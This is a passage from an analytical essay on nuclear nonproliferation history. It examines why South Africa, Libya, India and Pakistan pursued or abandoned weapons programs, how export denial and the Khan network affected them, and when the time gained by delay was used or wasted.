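All three explanations concern why the government stopped wanting weapons it could already build. De Klerk had six bombs, most of the parts for a seventh, and the people and equipment to make more. Denial may have left him with fewer bombs to dismantle, but a lack of means was not why he gave them up. South Africa is therefore evidence that a government can change its mind after a program succeeds, which makes a failed attempt at prevention somewhat less final than it seems. But of the ten states that have acquired nuclear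 weapons, it is the only one that has given them up.

Inability to build a bomb does not explain South Africa's restraint since then. Its engineers kept enough skill for some local firms to supply centrifuge equipment to the Khan network, and NTI reports that the country still has a large stock of highly enriched uranium. No South African government since 1994 is known to have tried to turn that uranium back into weapons.

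## Libya: thirty years without a weapon, and the 2003 renunciation

The South African firms that worked for the Khan network were helping to equip Libya, the network's largest customer. Colonel Muammar Gaddafi, who seized power there in 1969, tried for more than thirty years to get a nuclear weapon. He gave up in December 2003, before Libya had enriched any uranium. Suppliers had repeatedly refused him, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials about the program, argues that Libya failed because its government was too weak to run such a project.

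### What Libya tried to buy

In 1970 Gaddafi's deputy asked China to sell Libya nuclear weapons, according to Braut-Hegghammer's chapter in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich 2013). When that failed, Libya looked abroad for the means to make its own. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but hid much of its later nuclear work from inspectors.

Uranium was easy to get. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the agency's overview of the whole program. Centrifuges can only use uranium that a chemical plant has converted into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and Libya never acquired a plant that could do this. The following list of its main attempted purchases combines the IAEA's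 findings with NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*:

| Year | What Libya sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 20 calutrons from a French company | The French government blocked the sale |
| 1976 | A large French power reactor | France canceled after foreign objections |
| 1982 | A Belgian uranium conversion plant | Libya got a basic design but no plant |
| 1984 | Belgian help with a Soviet power reactor | The firm declined under American pressure |
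| 1984 | Centrifuge technology, offered by A.Q. Khan | Libya turned the offer down |
| 1986 | A small Japanese conversion plant in modules | It arrived, but Libya never ran it |
| Late 1980s | A pilot reprocessing plant of German design | Libya got incomplete drawings |
| 1991 | Khan's centrifuges | A UN embargo left much of the equipment in Dubai |

The two sources differ about the Belgian conversion plant. NTI reports that the supplier refused the sale after American analysts suspected that Libya wanted the plant for an enrichment program. The IAEA says only that the plant was never built. Another IAEA report, from 2004, adds that negotiations had begun in 1981 and covered three separate projects, none of which went ahead. A refusal is the most likely explanation, but the IAEA's account does not confirm it.

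Libya got the reprocessing drawings through a middleman who had also helped its chemical weapons program. Engineers who worked on the drawings told the IAEA that they knew the work was secret and that the plant had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was. The plant could have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The drawings Libya showed inspectors lacked the most sensitive parts, and Libya said it had received no equipment.

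Meanwhile Libya tried to develop a centrifuge at home. A foreign expert worked on one with Libyan technicians from the early 1980s until about 1992, but they never got a machine to run.

### The turn to the Khan network

Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The Libyan official who met him decided that Libya had too few trained people to use it. Talks resumed in 1989, and by January 1991 Libya had agreed to buy centrifuges and received some drawings and components. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions because Libya would not hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The embargo stopped most of the delivery. Some of the equipment stranded in Dubai went to Iran, so keeping it out of Libya may have helped Iran's nuclear program.

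Libya went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, but it did not run one successfully until October 2000. It then ordered 5,000 centrifuges of a better design and soon raised the order to 10,000. Braut-Hegghammer puts the price at $100 million to $200 million and describes the purchase as essentially a complete enrichment plant, able to supply enough uranium for several weapons a year. The network drew on companies and workshops in 13 countries. Large shipments of parts began to arrive in December 2002.

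On 3 October 2003 the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy diverted a German-owned cargo ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto on its way from Dubai to Libya. Five of its containers held thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. American and British weapons experts visited Libyan sites later that month, and on 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

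### How close Libya came

Opinions of the program varied widely. American officials at first called it much more advanced than they had expected, but two years later a US commission on intelligence called Libya "an inept bungler". Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the program both thought Libya had been five years from a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer reports their estimate in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* but considers it unrealistic.

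IAEA inspectors estimated that Libya was three to four years from starting the enrichment plant, and it would still have needed people to run it. The parts delivered for the 10,000 machines included no rotating parts, so Libya could not assemble the machines. It had not finished setting up small groups of the older centrifuges when it moved the equipment in 2002.

Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride. It had asked the network for about 20 tonnes and received about two. Two tonnes of natural uranium hexafluoride contain less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235, while the South African estimates in the previous section imply roughly 27 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for an implosion weapon, the type shown in the drawings that Khan gave Libya. NTI nevertheless suggests that the two tonnes could have yielded one weapon. Libya told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to evaluate the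 drawings. Inspectors found no sign of work on a weapon and concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

Much of the early history depends on what Libya told the IAEA. Libya's first account left out its dealings with Khan before 1995, and it supplied the details only after members of his network had revealed them. The agency judged many of Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim but no credible evidence against the claim. The findings about 2003 are firmer because inspectors could examine the equipment.

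### A weak state that had to buy

Braut-Hegghammer (2016) argues in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, a summary of her book *Unclear Physics*, that dictators like Gaddafi weaken state institutions to protect themselves and then lack the means to plan or check a complicated project. Gaddafi dismantled most of the Libyan state in the 1970s. His nuclear scientists often did not come to work, but they were too scarce to fire. Some of the Egyptians he hired went on strike and apparently won better conditions. Staff left expensive equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet research reactor.

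Khan's 1984 offer is strong evidence for her view. Libya had a willing seller and turned him down because it could not use what he was selling. This account comes from the Libyan side, but it fits the three years Libya later took to get one ready-made centrifuge running.

Supplier refusals still mattered. In her 2013 chapter, Braut-Hegghammer herself wrote that the pace and direction of the program depended largely on what Libya could find on the market, and that tighter controls made the search harder in the 1980s. A country with capable engineers can replace a missing part, but Libya depended on foreign suppliers for nearly all its equipment. It needed someone to sell it a complete plant and perhaps help run it, and the main suppliers had agreed to restrain that kind of sale. Their restraint therefore probably held Libya back more than it did Brazil or South Africa, which could develop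 enrichment themselves.

Buying technology also exposed the program. Libya's clumsy attempts to acquire sensitive technology in the 1980s led the United States to work harder at denying Libya access to it. By 2000, according to Montgomery, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and they later tracked the *BBC China*'s cargo from the factory. They let the network operate until it seemed dangerous.

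The clearest delay came from the UN embargo. Libya agreed to buy centrifuges in 1991 and received its first complete ones in 1997, so the embargo delayed it by six years at most. Without that delay, Libya might have reached its 2003 position in 1997 and started the enrichment plant in 2000 or 2001. It would then have had two or three years before the renunciation to enrich enough uranium and build a weapon. A capable government might have managed that, but Libya almost certainly would not have. The embargo may not explain all six years, because Libyan officials also thought the information they got from Khan in 1991 was not worth the price. The UN imposed the embargo to punish Libya for the Lockerbie bombing, so any delay it caused was not the result of nuclear export controls.

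### Why Gaddafi gave up the program

Libya was negotiating with Western governments and buying nuclear equipment at the same time:

| Date | Pressure and talks | Nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The United States imposes sanctions | The Japanese conversion plant arrives |
| 1992 | The UN imposes sanctions over Lockerbie; Libya signals that it would discuss its weapons programs | The embargo blocks Khan's delivery |
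| 1997 | Gaddafi signals that he would settle the Lockerbie case | The first complete centrifuges arrive |
| 1999 | Libya hands over the suspects, the UN suspends its sanctions, and Libya again seeks talks with the United States | |
| 2000–02 | The United States becomes more hostile after the attacks of September 2001 | Libya orders 10,000 centrifuges and receives weapon drawings |
| March 2003 | Libya offers Britain and the United States talks on its weapons, days before the invasion of Iraq | Libya keeps buying |
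| August–September 2003 | Libya accepts responsibility for Lockerbie, and the UN then votes to end its sanctions | |
| October 2003 | American and British experts begin visits | The *BBC China* is stopped |
| December 2003 | Libya renounces its weapons programs | |

Libya had offered to negotiate eleven years before the Iraq war, so the war cannot explain why it first wanted to. But Libya still placed its largest order after those earlier offers. Braut-Hegghammer calls this hedging. Reformers in the government wanted better relations with the West, while military leaders and revolutionary hardliners thought concessions would leave the regime exposed. Some officials also had a personal stake in the program, allegedly including profits from the black-market purchases.

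Sanctions best explain why the reformers gained influence. Libya had suffered serious economic problems since the mid-1980s. In the early 1990s, Gaddafi survived coup attempts, an Islamist uprising and an assassination attempt. The United States refused to discuss other subjects until Libya had settled the Lockerbie case. After the UN suspended its sanctions in 1999, American officials made clear that US sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons (Cirincione and Prasad 2004, *One Year Later in Libya*). The Lockerbie settlement thus left the weapons programs as a main obstacle to normal relations.

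In 1992, Libya was already offering to talk, and embargo and incompetence had held up its program. The United States refused to negotiate at that stage, which the 270 deaths at Lockerbie may have justified, but the delay gave Libya time to acquire most of its centrifuge equipment before serious talks on weapons began.

Fear of attack better explains the timing of the 2003 decision. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* (Cigar 2012) recounts a claim by Libya's former foreign minister that President George W. Bush threatened in 2001 to destroy Libya's weapons if Gaddafi kept them. Libya made its approach in March 2003, as American troops gathered around Iraq. Cirincione and Prasad accept that the troops had some effect, but doubt that Gaddafi expected an invasion and think he mainly wanted Western trade. Both sides had reason to slant their accounts, since Libyan officials did not want to look frightened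 and the American and British governments needed a success to justify the war in Iraq.

The seizure of centrifuge parts from the *BBC China* probably helped to conclude talks that were already under way. By September 2003 the talks had slowed, and Gaddafi seemed to be losing interest. After the seizure, American officials gave the Libyans photographs of the parts and a recording of a call between Khan and the head of their program. Libya could no longer deny what it was doing or count on its only major supplier. Blocking the shipment seems to have led the government to give up the program sooner, as well as slowing it.

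### What the bargain was worth

Libya quickly carried out most of what it had agreed to. In January 2004 American planes flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya's nuclear and missile programs. By September the United States had lifted its travel ban and released about $1 billion in frozen Libyan assets.

Gaddafi was complaining within a year of the renunciation. Libya had wanted a security guarantee and did not get one. American and British negotiators had hinted that they would sell it military equipment, but it is unclear exactly what they promised. Libyan officials who spoke to Braut-Hegghammer in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated, and said the deal had done little for the economy. In November 2009 Gaddafi temporarily stopped a shipment of enriched uranium that he had agreed to send abroad. His son gave as reasons the slow easing of trade restrictions, the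 lack of arms sales and a lack of respect.

In March 2011 the United States and then NATO began air strikes in support of a Libyan uprising. By October rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. His son Saif al-Islam said that one of Gaddafi's most difficult considerations in 2003 had been the risk that disarming would make it easier for Western governments to back such a revolt. During the war, someone close to Gaddafi told a Russian reporter that his only regret was ending the nuclear program.

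That regret assumes the program would have worked. If Libyan officials were right that a weapon was five years away, Gaddafi could have had one by 2011, and foreign governments would have been much more reluctant to bomb him. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Gaddafi gave up equipment that he would probably never have turned into a weapon, and got eight years of better relations in return. Keeping the equipment could also have provoked an earlier attack.

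Iran and North Korea presented Libya as a warning against giving up nuclear programs. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, compared the rewards Gaddafi had accepted to a child's chocolate, and in 2016 North Korea's state news agency cited Libya and Iraq as regimes destroyed after giving up their programs, according to the Stimson Center. Both governments had an interest in making this argument. North Korea had tested a bomb five years before Gaddafi fell, so his death cannot explain its program, though it may have made disarmament harder to negotiate. Iran still agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief.

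The intervention damaged the credibility of American promises in any future bargain more than the Iranian and North Korean statements can show. Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that sanctions work only if a government believes it can escape punishment by complying. He counts Libya among several cases that weakened this belief, along with the American withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018. Under the framework in the second section, breaking a promise to one government that has disarmed lowers the annual chance that others will disarm, which makes delaying their programs less useful.

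The bargain looks better for the rest of the world. Libya remained violent and unstable after 2011, and in 2013 an army battalion controlled a site that held about 6,400 barrels of uranium concentrate. A UN panel saw no significant security risk, because the material would need extensive processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. If Gaddafi had kept his program and succeeded, the barrels might have held highly enriched uranium instead.

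## India and Pakistan: programs that denial did not stop

The Khan network began as a way of buying parts for Pakistan's own enrichment plant. Pakistan wanted the plant because it feared India, which had defeated it in a war in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Suppliers cut off much of their nuclear trade with both countries, but both continued their programs and tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in May 1998. Critics of export controls often cite South Asia as proof that denying technology to a determined government makes it more self-sufficient and more determined. It is easy to document that both countries became more self-sufficient, but much harder to find evidence that denial made them more determined.

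### India's 1974 test and the cutoffs

The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956 as foreign aid and paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a critical account of Canadian reactor sales. The United States provided the heavy water. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) notes that the safeguards were lax. India separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant, also at Trombay.

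India had promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. Schneider (1974) recalled in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test, that the United States had reminded India of the terms in 1970 and made clear that it did not count nuclear explosives as a peaceful use. India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken any promise.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it permanently in 1976. The United States moved more slowly. It had sold India two power reactors at Tarapur, which needed enriched uranium that India could not make. The 1978 law required full-scope safeguards, which India refused. But State Department officials feared that they would lose control over Tarapur's spent fuel, which contained plutonium, if the break was abrupt. President Carter approved further shipments in 1980, apparently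 without the commitments his officials had wanted, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). France later took over as Tarapur's supplier, followed by China and Russia.

None of this affected the equipment that had produced the plutonium. CIRUS was running, India could make its fuel, and the reprocessing plant was Indian. Suppliers could withhold only what India still needed to buy, and most of that was for generating electricity.

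### The cost to civilian power

Canada's withdrawal left India with a half-built power reactor in Rajasthan. Indian engineers finished it, but it started up in 1980, several years late. India also had to make its own heavy water, and its first heavy water plants produced much less than planned. In 1984 the government set a target of 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but India had less than 3,000 by then. Denial was only one cause of the shortfall, since the program was also short of money and slow at construction.

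The cutoff pushed India to build up its own industry. By the mid-1980s its engineers had opened two power reactors at Kalpakkam, near Madras, based on the Canadian design. Canada had required international inspections at the reactors in Rajasthan, but Kalpakkam had no foreign supplier to require them, so it was not inspected. Denial slowed India's nuclear power program but also left more of it outside safeguards, as had happened with enrichment in Argentina and Brazil.

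In August 1985 India started a new research reactor at Trombay, the 100-megawatt Dhruva. Plutonium output in such reactors is roughly proportional to power, so Dhruva could make about two and a half times as much as CIRUS. Fuel problems kept it from running at full power until 1988.

Denial could most plausibly have slowed the weapons program by causing a shortage of heavy water, which Dhruva and the power reactors both needed. India received some of the smuggled Soviet heavy water, and it would have had little reason to buy any if it had plenty of its own. But CIRUS kept making plutonium throughout, so a late or poorly supplied Dhruva would have limited the size of the arsenal without preventing India from building one.

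### Why India waited 24 years to test again

India had moved slowly even when suppliers were generous. A 1964 State Department report, described by IBTimes UK, noted that India was changing the fuel in CIRUS as often as every six months. Such short runs suit the production of weapons-grade plutonium. The report concluded that India could begin developing weapons if it chose to. India did not conduct its first test until ten years later, although nobody was denying it nuclear technology in that time.

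The 24 years that followed also look more like political choice than technical delay. In July 1979 a CIA analyst thought India would need at least two years to produce an acceptable weapon. It may have needed longer, because a device that works in a shaft requires much more development to become a bomb that an aircraft can carry. Even if that had taken six years, India could have tested a weapon by the mid-1980s.

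Successive prime ministers decided otherwise:

- Morarji Desai, in office from 1977 to 1979, pledged that India would not develop nuclear weapons.
- Indira Gandhi had a test site prepared in the early 1980s but called off the test.
- P.V. Narasimha Rao prepared to test in 1995, then stopped after American satellites detected the work and Washington objected.
- Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose party had campaigned on a promise to adopt nuclear weapons, took office in March 1998 and tested that May.

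Some weapons work continued during the pause in testing, and by the end of the 1980s India was assembling the parts of a usable arsenal. Fear of foreign penalties also helped restrain its leaders, most visibly in 1995, which counts in favor of sanctions and diplomatic pressure. Export denial probably accounts for at most a few of the 24 years between tests, and possibly for none.

### What India received in 2008

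By 2008 India's mines could not supply enough uranium for its reactors, which were running at about half capacity. Suppliers therefore had something valuable to offer, as they had with Argentina and Brazil. Those two countries had accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities, but India agreed to inspections of only 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, and kept its weapons.

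The United States at first considered asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set criteria for India to meet. According to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell reactors to India, instead insisted on an exception for India alone, without criteria. Once India could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it could reserve more of its own uranium for weapons.

The exemption undid most of the harm that denial had done to India's electricity supply, but it also made future refusals less of a deterrent. A government considering a weapons program could conclude that suppliers will eventually resume sales to a country that is important enough. Few countries are as important as India, however. Pakistan asked for equal treatment and did not get it, although China continued to sell it reactors.

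### Pakistan loses one plant and builds another

Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, soon after the country's defeat by India. In 1973, Pakistan began negotiating to buy a French reprocessing plant. The plant, at Chashma, would have been the right size to process fuel from Pakistan's only power reactor, a Canadian-built reactor near Karachi. The reactor was under safeguards, but the CIA thought Pakistan might manage to divert some of the fuel.

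The United States spent two years trying to stop the sale. In 1977 the Carter administration considered offering Bhutto combat aircraft and economic aid in return for dropping the contract, but the army overthrew him that July. In September the administration quietly cut off development aid to the new ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. France then proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of plutonium and uranium, which was unsuitable for a bomb. Zia's refusal convinced the French government that he wanted a weapon, and it withdrew from the contract in 1978.

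After the cancellation, Pakistani officials looked for other sellers to help them finish the plant but had little success, and the building at Chashma remained an empty shell for decades, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. This strongly supports Gheorghe's claim that suppliers can close the market for whole plants.

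But Pakistan was already working on uranium enrichment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a firm that did research for Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan at the end of 1975. Pakistani agents then bought components piecemeal in Europe and North America, through front companies and other intermediaries that hid their purpose. Dutch authorities had suspected Khan of spying in 1975 and may have had the best chance to stop him.

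American analysts were watching for a plutonium program. In April 1978 the CIA thought that losing the French plant would make a Pakistani explosive program much less likely. That October the United States resumed aid, on the stated assumption that Pakistan did not intend to develop a nuclear capability. By then American officials had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy centrifuge technology.

### When a Pakistani weapon became possible

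American estimates of the earliest date for a Pakistani bomb changed several times:

| Date of estimate | What analysts expected |
|---|---|
| August 1974 | No weapon before 1980, and then only with extensive foreign help |
| December 1975 | A plutonium device as early as 1978, if Pakistan had a reprocessing plant |
| April 1978 | Even a very crude device "many years away" |
| January 1979 | A plutonium device by 1982; a uranium device ready to test by 1983, but more likely 1984 |
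| June 1981 | A workable device probably within Pakistan's ability, but too little fissile material for a test before 1983 |

The last two estimates were good. Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983, according to the National Security Archive, which relies on David Albright's research. Over the next two years it carried out cold tests, which check a bomb's components without a nuclear explosion. It is less certain when Pakistan had a weapon ready for use. In 1987 American officials were still arguing about how close Zia was to a threshold he had promised not to cross, and in October 1990 President George H.W. Bush concluded that Pakistan had a bomb (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

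Pakistan took about eleven years from Bhutto's decision to produce enough uranium for a weapon. Losing the French plant probably delayed the weapon by less than three years. The five-year gap between the 1975 estimate and the actual date overstates the delay, because the estimate was the earliest technically possible date and depended on a French plant that was nowhere near complete in 1978. France would probably have needed until about 1980 to finish it, and Pakistan would then have had to divert and process enough fuel.

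Controls on parts came next, in November 1978, when Britain and the United States began asking other suppliers to stop selling dual-use equipment to Pakistan. By August 1981 the United States had made about 300 such requests. Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported on the results that month. The Wilson Center quotes the agency's claim of a "two-year delay" to enrichment. The campaign blocked centrifuge parts from Switzerland and some from France, although 1,000 of the French parts had already gone through. West Germany agreed to stop several kinds of export only after repeated requests.

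The claim is plausible but generous, since the agency was judging a campaign it had helped to run. In January 1979, intelligence analysts thought export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program, because Pakistan probably already had the critical designs and expertise. Pakistan had its uranium by the date they had forecast. If the controls delayed the program by two years after that forecast was made, the analysts must have either underestimated Pakistan's speed by two years or already allowed for the controls.

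Pakistan also lost time for reasons that had little to do with export refusals. Its stolen centrifuge plans lacked a Dutch solution to the vibrations that made the machines crash, and Kemp estimates that the design took six years to complete. If engineers were still solving such problems when a part arrived late, the wait for that part may not have delayed the program.

### Whether denial hardened Pakistan's resolve

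Suppliers are most likely to refuse the governments they think most likely to build a bomb, so the fact that those governments tend to be stubborn is weak evidence that refusal hardened their resolve. Better evidence would be that a government did more after a refusal than it needed to replace what it had lost, and that no other change explained the extra effort.

The order of events in Pakistan counts against the theory. Bhutto said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get their own. He started the program in 1972, before any supplier had refused him anything. The enrichment project was under way by 1976, two years before France canceled the reprocessing plant. Bhutto may have expected trouble over the French contract, since Canada and the United States were already pressing him, but India's test had given him enough reason to want a second route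 to a bomb.

Statements by Pakistani officials are the best evidence on the other side. In 1978 Agha Shahi, who ran the foreign ministry, told the Americans that Pakistan had "the unfettered right to do what it wishes". He and his colleagues insisted that no Pakistani government could promise, even privately, not to reprocess. Zia said relations were at their "lowest ebb". When Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, pressed Shahi in March 1979, Shahi complained of an ultimatum and a double standard that favored India.

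The resentment was probably real, but these men were also bargaining, and they could discourage American pressure by warning that it would backfire. They did not always sound angry. In August 1978, as Pakistan announced the loss of the French plant, its foreign secretary told the American ambassador "with unusual animation" that the issue was over and relations could return to normal. He may have wanted the aid back, or known that enrichment was going well.

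American intelligence reports from the time linked Pakistan's resolve to India's actions. In July 1979 the CIA expected Indian military preparations to make Pakistan more resistant to foreign pressure. In April 1980 it reported that Indian talk of further nuclear explosions had strengthened Pakistani determination, and that officials in Islamabad believed Washington had become "reconciled" to their program. The analysts linked Pakistan's growing confidence to weaker American pressure, which is the reverse of what the hardening theory predicts.

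Pakistan's nuclear program continued after American aid resumed, which suggests that American penalties had not been driving it. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that Pakistani agents were trying to buy bomb components in 1982, and that by 1986 Pakistan was breaking a promise not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. This evidence applies only to the aid cutoff, because the effort to block exports continued.

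Budgets are of limited use for judging resolve. Neither India nor Pakistan published separate figures for its weapons work. Spending would also have risen after a supplier's refusal even if resolve had not, because making equipment at home costs more than buying it.

India fits the theory even less well. It tested its first device while suppliers were still cooperating, then went 24 years without another test after they cut it off. Indian leaders resented the cutoffs and used them to justify self-reliance, but they had wanted self-reliance since the 1950s and had refused safeguards on their imports from the start.

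The evidence therefore favors the explanation that suppliers denied exports to governments that were already determined. It cannot rule out that denial also hardened their resolve slightly, and even a slight effect could cancel the benefit of delay. Suppose denial stretched a nine-year program to eleven years. If the program had a 5 percent chance of ending each year, the delay would raise the chance that it ended before completion from 37 to 43 percent. If resentment lowered the annual chance to 4.1 percent, that gain would disappear. Archival evidence is unlikely to be precise enough to detect a difference that small. In Pakistan's case, the annual chance was probably close to zero from the beginning because the fear of India never went away, so neither delay nor resentment could have made much difference.

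### Home industry and the buying network

According to Williamson's report, the American campaign aimed to exploit Pakistan's weakness in engineering and management by forcing it to manufacture equipment that more advanced countries could have made to order. Having to make its own parts delays a country only until it can make good copies. After that, no supplier can threaten to withhold them.

Pakistan quickly learned to make some restricted items itself. Britain acted too late to stop a shipment of inverters, for example, and Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy them. India went further, and by the 1980s it could build reactors and make their fuel and heavy water. Export controls delayed both countries by years, but both ended up with a permanent nuclear industry of their own.

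This drawback is partly unavoidable. Open trade would have built some of the same skills, because a country that buys equipment also learns from it, as India did from the Canadian reactors. Inspectors would have seen more of the resulting plants only if suppliers had required safeguards as a condition of sale and the buyer had accepted them. India and Pakistan both resisted that condition.

The second lasting harm was the network, which a temporary obstacle for Pakistan had helped to create. Montgomery attributes the network to Pakistan's limited industry, which could not produce what the centrifuge design required. Khan and his associates built up contacts among foreign engineers, manufacturers and middlemen, and later used many of them to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea.

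Pakistan's secret purchasing was only partly a response to denial. In 1976 and 1977 few countries controlled the dual-use goods it was buying, and a legitimate customer could have ordered many of them openly. Pakistan's agents hid their purpose because an open order for centrifuge parts would have exposed a weapons program. Tighter controls after 1978 gave Pakistan more reason to rely on intermediaries who could get around them.

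The later sales also required a government that let them happen. India also evaded controls, but no comparable Indian network sold enrichment plants abroad. Montgomery notes that Khan worked with little or no oversight and that his laboratory competed destructively with Pakistan's plutonium program. Earlier controls on dual-use goods might have kept the network small. Once it existed, better supervision in Pakistan would have done more to prevent the sales than looser export rules.

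### What Washington did with the time

Export controls delayed Pakistan's program somewhat, and in early 1979 the country was still about four years from having enough uranium for a bomb. Supporters of controls can reasonably answer the charge that denial failed there by pointing out that nobody used those years to persuade Pakistan to stop.

The United States at first tried to apply pressure, announcing on 6 April 1979 that it had suspended aid to Pakistan because of the enrichment plant. The penalty was small, as the package it had resumed six months earlier was worth $77 million, with another $40 million under consideration. State Department officials had already concluded that aid would never give them "decisive leverage". Britain, France, the Netherlands and West Germany showed little interest in applying similar pressure.

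Arthur Hummel, the American ambassador in Islamabad, thought export controls alone would only delay Pakistan's nuclear program. In March 1979 he argued that only a security guarantee against India would meet Pakistan's needs. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed $290 million in military and economic aid, but colleagues dismissed the proposal as a buy-off that Congress would never accept. South Korea had stopped its program partly because it risked losing its alliance with the United States. Pakistan had no comparable protection, and Washington was unwilling to offer it.

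A regional settlement was the other possibility. Shahi said Pakistan would accept a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, a joint declaration or mutual inspections with India. The offer resembled the arrangement Argentina and Brazil later made. Desai rejected a joint agreement and told the American ambassador that if Pakistan prepared a test, he would act at once "to smash it". The Pakistani offer may have been insincere, since Shahi could expect India to refuse. India also had to consider China's arsenal, so a bargain with Pakistan alone would not have removed its reasons for keeping a nuclear option.

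By the middle of 1979 American officials believed they could make no further progress with Pakistan. They were already settling on a nuclear test as the only step that would bring a tough response, according to *Maintain Impediments*, a historian's account of the Carter policy. This retreat began before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but the invasion took it much further. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our non-proliferation policy", in a memo quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

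Carter's decisions followed that advice. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* records that the United States would resume military sales and urge Pakistan to put the nuclear problem "aside for solution later". Zia dismissed an offer of $400 million as "peanuts". He got far more from the Reagan administration, including F-16 aircraft, after Congress waived the law that had stopped the aid.

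The United States now had the leverage it had lacked in 1979, but it needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with evidence that Pakistan was ordering bomb components abroad. Zia denied it, and the aid continued. From 1985 the law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and Reagan did so. In 1987 American customs agents arrested a man trying to buy special steel for the enrichment plant. Reagan declined to apply a law that cut off aid in such cases, citing national security (National Security Archive).

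American officials had expected a close relationship to at least persuade Pakistan not to test, and Pakistan did not test until India did in 1998. That was a limited success, because Pakistan did not need a test to have a usable deterrent. Shahi had told the Americans in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it.

Firmer pressure probably would not have stopped the program. The 1979 cutoff had failed, though it involved little money, and a larger one would not have removed Zia's fear of India. But the United States never tried withholding the much larger aid of the 1980s while the outcome was still uncertain. Bush refused to certify Pakistan in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. By then, Pakistan had possessed enough uranium for a bomb for about seven years.

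## What decides whether bought time is used

Pakistan finished its weapons program despite the delays, whereas Argentina and Brazil, whose programs were also slow, reached a settlement. The difference depends on what else happened in that time, not on the number of years gained.

### How time pays off and how it goes to waste

A delay is useful if one of four things happens before the program succeeds:

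| What happens | Condition it needs | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| The government or the threat changes | New leaders want something else more than the weapon, or the danger that justified it recedes | The government opens secret sites or cuts the program's budget |
| The two sides strike a bargain | Each side has something the other wants and can keep delivering it for years | Equipment or fissile material leaves the country as the rewards arrive |
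| Someone discovers the program and acts | The discovery comes before a stock of fissile material exists, and the discoverer has the power to stop the work | Authorities seize shipments, or inspectors reach undeclared sites |
| Others prepare | A defense or a tighter rule would work, and somebody pays for it early | The defense or rule is in force before the program succeeds |

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons program when the threat on its borders receded, though by then it had six bombs. Libya gave up its program in a bargain, and a spy's reports led Taiwan to stop for good. Preparation has mattered least in the nuclear cases, because there is little defense against a bomb.

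The same years can also go to waste:

| What happens | Condition that allows it | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Attention moves on | No official or forum is responsible for using the delay | Meetings lapse and known gaps stay open |
| A rival interest takes priority | The government with the most leverage needs the buyer's help | Waivers and exemptions, despite intelligence about the program |
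| Another supplier appears | A seller outside the agreement has goods the buyer can use | The program gets past a blocked step without a home-made substitute |
| The program learns to do without imports | The buyer has capable engineers and enough industry | Foreign orders stop but construction continues |
| The state settles into hedging | Leaders value the option more than either a weapon or a settlement | Work stops short of a weapon, but the plants and staff remain |

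Several of these signs are ambiguous on their own. A government that stops ordering parts abroad may have given up, found a secret seller or learned to make the parts itself, and outsiders usually need access to the sites to find out which. Hedging is especially easy to mistake for success, as Taiwan's repeated promises to stop showed.

### Iraq: a program found after a war

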